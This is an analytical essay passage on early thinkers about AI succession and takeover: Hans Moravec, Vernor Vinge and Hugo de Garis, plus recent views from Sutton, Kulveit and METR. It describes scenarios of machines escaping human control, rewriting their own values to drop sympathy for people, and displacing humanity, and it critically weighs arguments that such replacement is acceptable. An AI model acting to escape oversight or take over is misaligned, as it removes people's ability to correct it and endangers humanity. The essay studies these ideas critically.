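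Moravec also thought of descent as passing on information. Robots would begin with human values, skills and dreams, and only the medium would change, as when music moved from vinyl to CD. "It is the tune that matters, not the platter," he told Robot Books. But a CD preserves a tune by playing the same notes, and Moravec expected the machines to redesign themselves until even he could not imagine what they would be like. What they had inherited from humans would eventually change too.

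Whether inheriting information amounts to survival also depends on who is supposed to survive. Moravec's best case for survival is an operation he described in 1978. A robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake and uses a button to check that each replacement feels the same. If a simulated brain can be conscious, that patient has a good claim to have survived, and a much stronger one than a person whose genome and diaries are in a machine's memory.

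Moravec answered that the machines could recreate the whole of human civilisation in simulation, atom by atom, with very little effort. But his own essay suggests that this would not save anyone who had already died. He observed that if someone's mind were radioed to the moon while the original kept running on Earth, there would be "two separate versions of you". A copy that machines built centuries after a takeover would likewise be a second person. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, have argued that continuity of memory and character matters more than strict identity. They might regard a copy as nearly as good as survival, but only if the machines made it faithfully.

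Reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in 1990, the British mathematician Roger Penrose called the idea of reconstructing the past by running physics backward "a total misconception", because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. Moravec later described a version that avoids this problem. In an extract from a book in progress, which the artist Dike Blair printed with *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the machines record living things as they absorb them, and the creatures carry on as simulations without noticing. This version still depends on the machines wanting to keep people.

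Moravec's remaining argument was that biological humanity would perish sooner or later anyway, from a virus, an asteroid or something else it could not handle. He therefore considered holding back the machines an "almost certain recipe for long term suicide". But if natural disasters had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, a thousand-year delay would carry about a 0.1% risk of extinction. Moravec would be accepting extinction within a century or two to avoid one that might be many thousands of years away. That makes sense only if being replaced by machines is not a disaster, so this argument depends on his others.

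### Would the machines keep human values?

All of Moravec's consolations require the machines to still care about humanity after long redesigning themselves and competing with one another. He knew he had to explain why they would, and suggested that each machine would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, much of it inherited from corporate law or human decency. Machines with long memories would also know who had cheated, so a good reputation would be extremely valuable.

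This gives the machines a good reason to be honest with one another but a much weaker one to be honest with people, because reputation mainly protects those who can trade or retaliate. Retired humans would have little to sell and no means of defence, so a machine could break its promises to them without losing a business partner, unless other machines cared how it treated humans.

Competition is a separate problem for Moravec's position, but a less serious one than it looks. Growing from one kilogram of machinery to the mass of the sun takes about a hundred doublings. Suppose some machines use a tenth of their resources to look after humanity and therefore grow a tenth more slowly. They will double only 90 times while their rivals double 100 times, and will end up with about a thousandth as much. If they use only one per cent, they will double 99 times and end up with half as much. So machines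 that look after humanity could survive the competition if doing so took a small enough share of their resources, and Moravec expected preserving people to take very little.

But competition would not make the machines kind in the first place. Moravec said that constitutions would occasionally change, by accident or after long study, and that the more effective ones would spread. If a change removed the machines' interest in humanity, nothing in this process would restore it. He told Platt that they would be interested in people for the same reason that people are interested in the origins of life, but that kind of interest need not lead them to leave the planet to humans.

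### "It is unstable"

Platt objected that Moravec was using a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied, and everything would depend on how people created it. He said that crafting the machines and the laws that controlled them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does", and he expected the best minds of the twenty-first century to work on it.

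Moravec also warned that an accident or human malice could produce a rogue with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He wanted to restrict the powers that companies could sell to people, and to forbid anyone on Earth to upgrade themselves without limit. He could be cautious in private life too. Platt mentions that he didn't drive, because he was uneasy about controlling so much dangerous mass.

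These precautions protect the retirement but do little to prevent the takeover from space that ends it. Moravec would regulate Earth strictly and give former humans "absolute freedom" in space. He considered defending the planet against threats from space, but only as a possible extension of the companies' police duties.

Moravec was also inconsistent about how much anyone could do. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and told Robot Books that stopping progress had become practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first agricultural civilisations began to compete. Yet in the same interview he recommended steering it. These views are compatible if people can influence the direction of progress but not its speed. But then the outcome is partly a choice, and he couldn't defend it as inevitable.

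### Weizenbaum and Penrose

According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of his own field, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair if it suggests that Moravec wanted anyone killed, but it is stronger as a criticism of the idea that a superior kind of being may rightly replace an inferior one.

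Moravec defended his position by saying that nobody would be forced into anything. People would choose whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that talks and seems to understand them. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this future, Moravec said they would "get used to it". But buying a cleaning robot doesn't mean agreeing to human extinction, and people who refused to buy one would be displaced along with everybody else.

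Penrose made a more careful case. In his review he called the brain operation "horrific", though Platt's readers may have thought he meant human extinction. As for the takeover, he was alarmed by the "equanimity" with which Moravec viewed a future beyond all human control. Natural selection had worked on living things for thousands of millions of years, and Penrose found it almost inconceivable that people could ever trust a similar process among machines.

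Penrose also complained that Moravec assumed a computation can be conscious. He conceded that if it can, people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. But the philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer could imitate the brain perfectly and still feel nothing. If Searle was right, humanity would surrender the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose believed that brains do something no computer can do, so machines would never truly understand anything and people would remain in charge.

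Penrose has held that for any theorem-proving machine there is a true statement that people can see to be true but the machine can't prove. Moravec (1995) answered with a joke in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, in which a far-future robot arguing with Penrose offers him the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that the sentence is true, but Penrose can't believe it without making a mistake. So if such sentences show that machines are inferior to people, they also show that Penrose is inferior to the robot.

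This answers Penrose's argument from logic rather well, but it doesn't address his worry about trust. The robot says it keeps rejuvenating Penrose out of fondness and gratitude, which assumes what Penrose doubted.

Moravec also replied to Searle's best-known thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese conducts a conversation in it by following rules. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimated that this person would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. The estimate is a good reason to distrust intuitions about whether such a system understands, but it doesn't show that the system does understand. With Platt, Moravec fell back on asking how anyone could prove that a robot which seems conscious is not. That argument might justify treating robots kindly, but it is far too weak to justify replacing every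 creature known to be conscious with them.

### A calm that came before the argument

Moravec did not assume that robots would leave humanity in charge, but he may have been complacent about how displacement would go. He expected it to be painless, and he expected the machines to remember people fondly and bring them back. He had little evidence for any of these expectations, and each makes displacement easier to welcome.

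The charge that Moravec was complacent about value is more serious. He was not indifferent to extinction in general, since he wanted to protect the future from asteroids and viruses and thought it would be a tragic failure if humanity stagnated. His position was coherent because he valued the growth of intelligence and did not much mind whether humans carried it on.

However, Moravec was fond of machines long before he had any arguments for it. His preface traces *Robot* to a construction set he played with before he started school. He told Blair that as a child he was very disappointed to realise that he wasn't a robot, and told Platt that he had been "obsessively committed" to robots "for whatever neurotic reason". This doesn't refute his arguments, but they are weakest where he needed them to show that people would lose nothing important, and hope probably helped him to accept them.

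Moravec proposed far more control over the machines than Good did. But although he called the machines' laws humanity's most important task, he spent his time on robot navigation. In 1998 he was pursuing a business plan for factory vehicles that could work in unmapped areas, and he planned to devote the next decade to mass-market robots. In fairness, no robot of the time could have understood a law, let alone obeyed one. He also didn't regard human extinction as a catastrophe, so his failure to work harder at preventing it followed from his values.

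### Succession since Moravec

Later, Bill Joy used Moravec's forecast as a warning, while Hugo de Garis agreed with Moravec that godlike machines would be worth more than people but expected a war over whether to build them.

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain power and resources over time. Sutton added that people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as something alien. Feeling proud of the machines would not make them conscious or kind. His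 argument for inevitability resembles Moravec's argument from competition, and it shows at most that succession will happen.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer and entrepreneur, describes a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. Moravec had used the same phrase in 1993, but he largely assumed that the machines would deserve it. Faggella wants them to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value, and he worries that a race between developers will produce machines that lack both qualities. His conditions address the biggest gap in Moravec's argument, but they make succession depend on a test for consciousness, which nobody has.

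In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tried to explain why such views spread. He argued that believing AI may destroy humanity is painful, especially for people helping to build it. An idea that makes the replacement of humanity seem noble or inevitable relieves that pain, so it tends to catch on whether or not it is true. This is close to a theory of complacency in value, except that the cause is fear, whereas in the complacency claim it is hope. The explanation fits Moravec less well than it might fit an AI developer today, because he published his view in 1978, when hardly anyone was worried, and he seems to have been attracted to it from the start.

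Explaining why people believe something can't show that it is false. The better argument against succession is that its defenders often present replacement and stagnation as the only options, when there are others. People could keep machines as tools, improve themselves gradually, or wait until they understand consciousness better. Waiting has drawbacks, but it leaves succession possible later, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. If people now alive have any claim to decide what happens to them, even an excellent successor would need their consent.

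In April 2026 Moravec agreed to an interview with a journalist, after almost two decades of saying little in public. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drafted questions for it, published as *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), some of which concern his forecasts. Moravec had expected humanlike reasoning only in the last of his four generations of robots, but AI systems now write, code and reason well while robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. The abilities of these systems also count against Penrose's expectation that machines would never achieve real intelligence, though not against Searle's worry that machines feel nothing.

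Gwern also asks whether Moravec still believes that displacement is "the best thing we could hope for". The phrase is Platt's, and Elon University's database of predictions lists it as a paraphrase, but it fairly summarizes what Moravec told him. Other questions are whether people have the right to create a species that will dispose of them, and whether "swift and painless" was naive. The list as revised by OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro includes the question of what mechanism would make the transition painless "rather than predatory, chaotic, or indifferent". Moravec had described ways to tax the machines, police them and pay everyone a pension, but he never described a way to make the transition painless.

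## Vernor Vinge, 1983 to 2008: an optimist's warnings

Moravec described the age of robots in detail, including its taxes and pensions, but Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could describe what would follow superhuman intelligence. In January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces this passage, along with a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge later called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

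Good had already argued that machines would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge added that people would then be unable to forecast events, because the ideas driving those events would no longer come from people. He had run into this problem as a novelist, and wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He was partly joking, but he kept returning to the idea that if the Singularity never came, a catastrophe might be the reason.

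### Four routes and a deadline

Ten years later he developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network might wake up, together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes makes the forecast safer, but less so than if the routes were independent. If they were, and each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%. But Vinge based his forecast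 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and the first three routes all needed it. In 2003 he added that the biological route did too, indirectly.

Charles Platt, the journalist who later profiled Moravec, pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore committed himself to dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, whereas Moravec postponed his.

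The dates depend heavily on how much computing power a mind needs. At a workshop in 1992, a few participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers would close the smaller gap in 15 years, by about 2007, and the larger one in 50, by about 2042. Vinge's range includes only the earlier date. He admitted that if the larger gap was the true one, there might never be a Singularity.

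If the singularity did come, Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He argued from evolution that other animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can imagine the results of a plan before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could run such simulations much faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. This makes a great acceleration believable, but it is a single precedent, and a slow one, since humans existed for well over a hundred thousand years before they began to farm.

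Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but wrote that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is a little harsh, since Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965, though only briefly. Vinge wrote that a machine like Good's would not be a human tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". But unlike rabbits, who had no say in what humans would want, the builders of a machine have at least some say in what it will want. Vinge doubted that this would help much, and he did not believe that confinement or built-in rules would hold.

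### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation give whoever adopts them an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A ban would also have to cover all four routes to the Singularity, which would mean forbidding a good deal of ordinary work on networks and medicine as well as AI.

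This is convincing about the early advances, but less so about the last one. If Vinge is right that nobody can control a superhuman machine, the country that builds it first can't count on keeping anything it wins. Suppose two rival countries could each build one. If its rival is holding back, a country faces the same gamble as anyone deciding whether to build Good's machine. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, the country does better to hold back too when the risk of catastrophe is above about 9%. But if the rival is already building, the country faces that risk anyway and may as well race.

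So both countries might build the machine, or neither might, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. Governments in deadly fear would prefer that nobody built it. Each would need to make sure that the other was holding back, which treaties with inspections sometimes make possible. Competition makes the outcome inevitable only if someone thinks the risk is small, or if nobody can tell which advance is the dangerous one. Vinge had some reason to expect the latter, because he thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

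The history of other dangerous technologies partly supports Vinge. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them, much as he would have predicted. But the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, did not start making them again even when it began to suspect the Soviets of cheating.

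Nuclear weapons have also spread less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. This is less reassuring about the Singularity, because limiting how many countries have a superhuman machine would not help much if a single one were enough to end the human era.

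Human cloning looks like a clearer success. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries forbid cloning a person, and nobody is known to have done it. However, a cloned child would give no country much of an advantage, so Vinge could reply that his argument doesn't apply. Gene editing is a better test, since improving human biology was one of Vinge's four routes. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and China made no visible attempt to exploit his lead. But the advantage was still remote, and governments may be less strict when it is close.

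Restraint seems to work best when the advantage is small or cheating is easy to detect. Automation offers a huge advantage, which makes any ban harder to maintain. But cheating may be easier to detect than Vinge could have expected in 1993, because developers now train the most capable AI systems in data centres that are very expensive and hard to hide.

A ban can also be worth having even if it eventually fails. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 64% chance of collapsing within fifty years, but it would last about fifty years on average. Vinge gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could prevent the Singularity forever. He said much less about whether people could delay it, or what they might do with the time.

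### Extinction and immortality

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, but that "may not be the scariest possibility". He was thinking of the ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability, for instance to run devices or handle the lower functions of a larger intelligence. Some of these lesser minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human, but with a dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These minds might be the closest thing to people left.

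He then imagined people getting everything they could ask for. Humans would become their own successors, treat kindly anyone who preferred to remain unaltered, and be able to live as long as the universe. But Vinge thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. An immortal would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could eventually have for the person it had once been. Superhuman minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, so it might be unclear where one person ended and another began.

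Vinge wrote that from one angle this fits people's happiest dreams, but from another it is "a lot like the worst case scenario". In the bad future, larger minds use humanlike minds as components, while in the good one, people willingly grow and merge into larger minds. Either way, there may be nobody left whom a person of 1993 would recognise. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" that can communicate only slowly.

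Vinge has a point, since it is hard to say what would count as murder, or as keeping a promise, among minds that constantly divide and recombine. But the people whom an extinction would kill are separate individuals, so ordinary morality applies to them. A humanlike mind that is miserable as a component of something larger is also badly off, however fast its connections are. His two futures still differ in whether people chose them and in how it feels to live in them, even if their inhabitants are strange.

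Vinge was ambivalent about the Singularity as a whole, but the only part he refused to judge was whether it would be good for people to turn into something unrecognisable. He treated extinction as plainly bad, and he wanted people to start the process in ways "less inimical than others", which would make no sense if no outcome were better than another. Moravec could welcome an extinction that left worthy heirs, whereas Vinge's best case required people to become the heirs themselves, so he is much harder to accuse of complacency about value. Even on the question he refused to judge, he leaned toward hope. He thought that much of what people value "need never be lost", and he ended the essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension.

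He was more guarded in 1995, when Kevin Kelly quoted him in *Wired*. In the passage, which Elon University reproduces, Vinge calls his own apocalyptic vision "very narrow". He says that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones, the human era would end, and things would be "completely unknowable" after that. If so, nobody has grounds to say that all will probably be well, or to put a number on the chance of extinction. Vinge gave no such number in any of these texts, so readers can't rule out that hope made extinction seem less likely to him than it should have.

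Vinge wrote that, for all his "rampant technological optimism", he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. This remark is hard to reconcile with the complacency claim, because his optimism was part of what worried him. He was confident that the technology would work, and soon. If he had doubted it, he would have had no reason to wish for a delay.

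### A path that might be safer

Vinge thought people could not prevent the Singularity but could influence how it began, just as small things can set off even the largest avalanche. His main suggestion was intelligence amplification, or using technology to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate artificial mind. He expected this to be much easier than developing AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

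Many of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He also wanted networks that people could use away from a desk, and decision-making software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it. Other proposals were more radical. He wrote that a brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that researchers might connect computers to the brains of developing animal embryos. Companies have since built a fair amount of this, including smartphones and brain implants, for ordinary commercial and medical reasons.

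Vinge had hoped that his list of proposals would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". By the end, he was sure only that the proposals were worth considering and might provide more options. An informal reviewer had told him that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". His choice to publish this, the best objection to his own proposal, suggests that he was not trying to reassure himself.

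He was less critical of AI research, and wrote that he was not proposing that it be "ignored or less funded", because progress in AI would often help intelligence amplification and vice versa. But if the route to the Singularity matters, it also matters which route gets there first, and funding affects that. His argument against bans doesn't address this, because a government can move money between fields without banning anything. He may have thought the fields were too entangled to separate. Or perhaps he saw no reason to favour his own route, having failed to show that it was safer. He took human extinction seriously but asked nobody to slow down. If Vinge was complacent, it was in this, although he was not building the machines himself.

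Chess has since shown another weakness in the plan. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament for mixed teams of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same happens in other fields, amplification will help people keep up with machines only for a while.

### Hard and soft takeoffs

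A later reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, includes notes that Vinge wrote in 2003. He still considered 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but thought he had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity: people might build powerful enough hardware and never work out how to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Each doubling of computing power would then improve software by the same amount, so going from a million computers to two million would help no more than going from one to two. If hardware improved exponentially, software would improve only linearly.

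The notes also distinguish a soft takeoff, which takes decades or longer and leaves time for planning and experiment, from a hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours. Vinge most feared a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries, with people surrendering all control to some very destructive goals. The competition he described makes this more likely, because countries that believe they cannot stop have a strong reason to hurry.

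In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but thought it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. He hoped intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up as events accelerated. He thought secret military work on it would be impossible to ban, so he wanted to encourage public research and spread the benefits to as many people as possible. By then his hope and fear no longer conflicted much, because they applied to different speeds of takeoff, though he gave no odds for either.

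The reprint also drops "rampant" from the remark about his optimism and "sometimes" from his admission that he would rather be further away. An editor may have made these cuts, so they are weak evidence that he had become more worried.

Two years later, Vinge (2007) considered the alternative in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He imagined elderly nerds wandering around retirement homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was. In this future, large software projects have failed so badly that there is little demand for faster hardware, and people call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". Nuclear and environmental dangers would remain, and he thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might become more dubious. His remedies included research on extending life, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would plan further ahead. He also wanted self-sufficient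 settlements in space, and urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to make reaching orbit at least ten times cheaper.

In the same talk he still called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This is less optimistic than it sounds, because it would be true even if catastrophe had a 60% chance, the Singularity 30% and stagnation 10%. Vinge had also acknowledged in 2005 that the Singularity might itself be catastrophic, so some of that 30% could end in catastrophe too. Like Good, he thought that humanity was in danger even without the machines, which gave him a reason to want them even if they might not be safe.

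In 2008 he returned to the hard takeoff in *Signs of the Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He imagined an experiment that succeeds and transforms the world within hours. In an excerpt that Gizmodo published, he based this possibility partly on how quickly early humans outpaced other animals and partly on malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which in 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. Slammer shows that a finished program can spread before anyone can react. But a worm only copies itself, while a machine making itself more intelligent would have to find a better design, which may take many experiments and a lot of computing. A machine might therefore take years to become dangerous and then spread within minutes.

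### Four years before the deadline

In notes for a talk to AI researchers in July 2010, Vinge (2010) wrote that his friends were asking, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He answered that he still expected the Singularity on the same timetable, unless there was a catastrophe. He died in March 2024. AI systems now outdo most people at many intellectual tasks but do not yet surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", his definition of the Singularity in 2007 and 2010.

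The most relevant evidence about Vinge's deadline comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR studied research at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This looks like an early stage of Vinge's runaway, in which people still do part of the work.

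The measurement is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It is also unclear how far the result applies to messier work without clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Such competition would also hamper the inspections that any agreement to stop would need.

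If the doubled pace continued until the end of 2030, four years would bring as much progress as eight years at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old rate, they would bring between five and six years' worth, and at three times, twelve. Nobody knows how much progress superhuman intelligence would require. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away. He thinks that would probably kill everyone. Unlike Vinge, he thinks it could be prevented, because people could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop.

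In 2003 Vinge named progress on large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel computers as two trends to watch. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, a design loosely inspired by the brain, and developers train them on many thousands of chips at once. The second trend has therefore supported his forecast about as strongly as he could have hoped. His half-serious law may still contain some truth, because developers have needed enormous increases in computing power to get this far. But linear progress can still reach the human level, and if AI systems then find better designs themselves, progress will no longer depend on hardware alone.

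Superhuman intelligence by 2030 is now a realistic possibility, though one serious bottleneck could easily take up the four years that remain. If it does arrive by then, the transition may take a few years. In 2003 Vinge used "soft takeoff" only for transitions lasting decades, but in 2005 he also counted those lasting a few years. He was hopeful about soft takeoffs because people would have time to plan and experiment, and a few years would give them much less time than decades would.

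## Hugo de Garis, 1989 to 2010: building what he feared

Unlike Vinge, who warned about superhuman machines but never tried to build one, Hugo de Garis spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains. For most of that time, he told the public that work like his might lead to humanity's extermination.

De Garis grew up in Australia, trained in mathematics and physics, and at forty went back to university in Brussels to study AI. While there, he predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether people or artilects should be the dominant species,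 and he called for a world conference to debate it.

### Why he did not expect docile machines

Good had made everything depend on the machine being docile. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an article for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) called it naive to expect artilects to obey human commands "with docility". He accepted that people would build intelligent, obedient machines, but he didn't count them as artilects. An artilect would improve itself through "Darwinian experiments", making random changes to its own structure and keeping the ones that worked. One of these changes might remove its sympathy for people, who would not be intelligent enough to predict this. Built-in rules like Asimov's would not help, because the machine might change those too.

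De Garis also asked how a machine could judge changes to its own standards. Every mind has some top-level structure that evaluates everything else, and nothing evaluates that structure. If an artilect altered it, the artilect would have no higher standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. He suspected that survival would have to be the test, as it is in evolution.

This is a good argument against trusting a machine that changes itself at random, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine would change itself that way. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep that part of itself unchanged, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. It could improve its memory or speed, test the changes on a copy, and reject any that affected its aims. It might make mistakes, and its builders would first have to give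 it the right aims. But de Garis included the worst case in his definition of an artilect, so he never had to consider how likely it was.

His own research made the worst case more likely because he developed his machines by artificial evolution. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote that people would have to "abandon all hope of fully understanding" evolved artilects.

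In 1990 de Garis still considered ways to prevent artilects from being built on Earth. A world government might impose a ban, or at least a moratorium. People who insisted on building artilects might do it on a distant planet, though the artilects could come back. But he wondered whether a permanent ban would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale, since it would stop evolution from taking its next step.

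### Sixteen neurons, then 75 million

For his doctorate, de Garis connected 16 simulated neurons to one another and to themselves, which made 256 connections. He recorded the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described the whole network. A computer generated random strings, used the network each string described to move a pair of stick legs, and measured how far the legs walked. It then copied the best strings, changed the copies by flipping a few digits or swapping sections between two strings, and tested them. After enough rounds, the legs walked well, although nobody had worked out how the network should control them.

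He planned to make an artificial brain out of thousands of these networks, or modules. Each would evolve to do one job, and people would then connect them. In 1993 he joined a laboratory in Kyoto and began announcing that he would build a brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers were then using no more than a few hundred, and some laughed at him.

Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine. It could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds and hold some 64,000 modules, or about 75 million neurons. De Garis wanted it to control a robot kitten by radio. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes a plan to update the kitten's whole brain 300 times a second. But *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a press report on Korkin's company, describes a kitten that walks only on a laptop screen.

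De Garis pointed out that 75 million was only "one order of magnitude off" his target. But that was the machine's capacity, most of which was unused. In early 2001 his team was still evolving single modules, for jobs such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down, and he admitted that he had no artificial brain to show. The machine could evolve a module in seconds, but a person had to specify what each one should do. A team that specified ten every working day would have needed about 25 years to fill the machine.

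Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later worked with de Garis, saw another limitation. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he explained that users had to specify exactly what output a module should give for each input. This works for detecting moving lines, but not for skills such as dealing with other minds, where there may be no single right output.

By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a research company in Brussels that had bought one of the four machines. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) reproduced de Garis's account of what happened to it. At first the power in the building often failed when someone turned the machine on. Later Starlab did not pay the full price, so the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab then went bankrupt, by which time de Garis had seen the machine running for about a month.

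He moved to Utah State University and worked on algorithms for quantum computers, which at the time had only about seven components. In 2006 he went to China. He told Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, that a $1,500 circuit board could now do the work of his half-million-dollar machine. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues at Xiamen University, described a four-year plan to build China's first artificial brain from 10,000 to 50,000 evolved modules. The project had a budget of 10.5 million yuan and was due to run until the end of 2011. None of his projects produced anything as intelligent as a real kitten. De Garis retired in 2010 to study mathematics and physics, according to Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*.

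### The artilect war

De Garis expected people to start killing one another over artilects before any artilect harmed them. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises an early version of the forecast, in which the supporters of artilects flee into space to build them and their opponents follow to destroy them. De Garis gave the details in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as his 2005 book.

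The paper divides humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, and see doing so as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will avoid the conflict, but de Garis thought they would make it worse. He calculated that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain, so a Terran would see an upgraded neighbour as an artilect in disguise.

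The Terrans could win only if they struck first, before artilects existed. They would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis predicted assassinations of company heads and attacks on robot factories, followed by a Terran coup against a world government and a purge of Cosmists. The Cosmists would fight back with late twenty-first-century weapons, and billions would die.

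People who expect an enemy to grow stronger have a motive to attack early, but they don't always act on it. After 1945 the United States was at first the only nuclear power and then much the stronger of two. The mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, but no president ordered an attack. Killing every Cosmist would not remove the danger either, because, as de Garis himself wrote, their vision would inspire new ones. A Terran government that controlled the world would do better to guard the factories that made the hardware. Goertzel doubted the forecast because he expected people to fight any future world war over religion, money and national pride.

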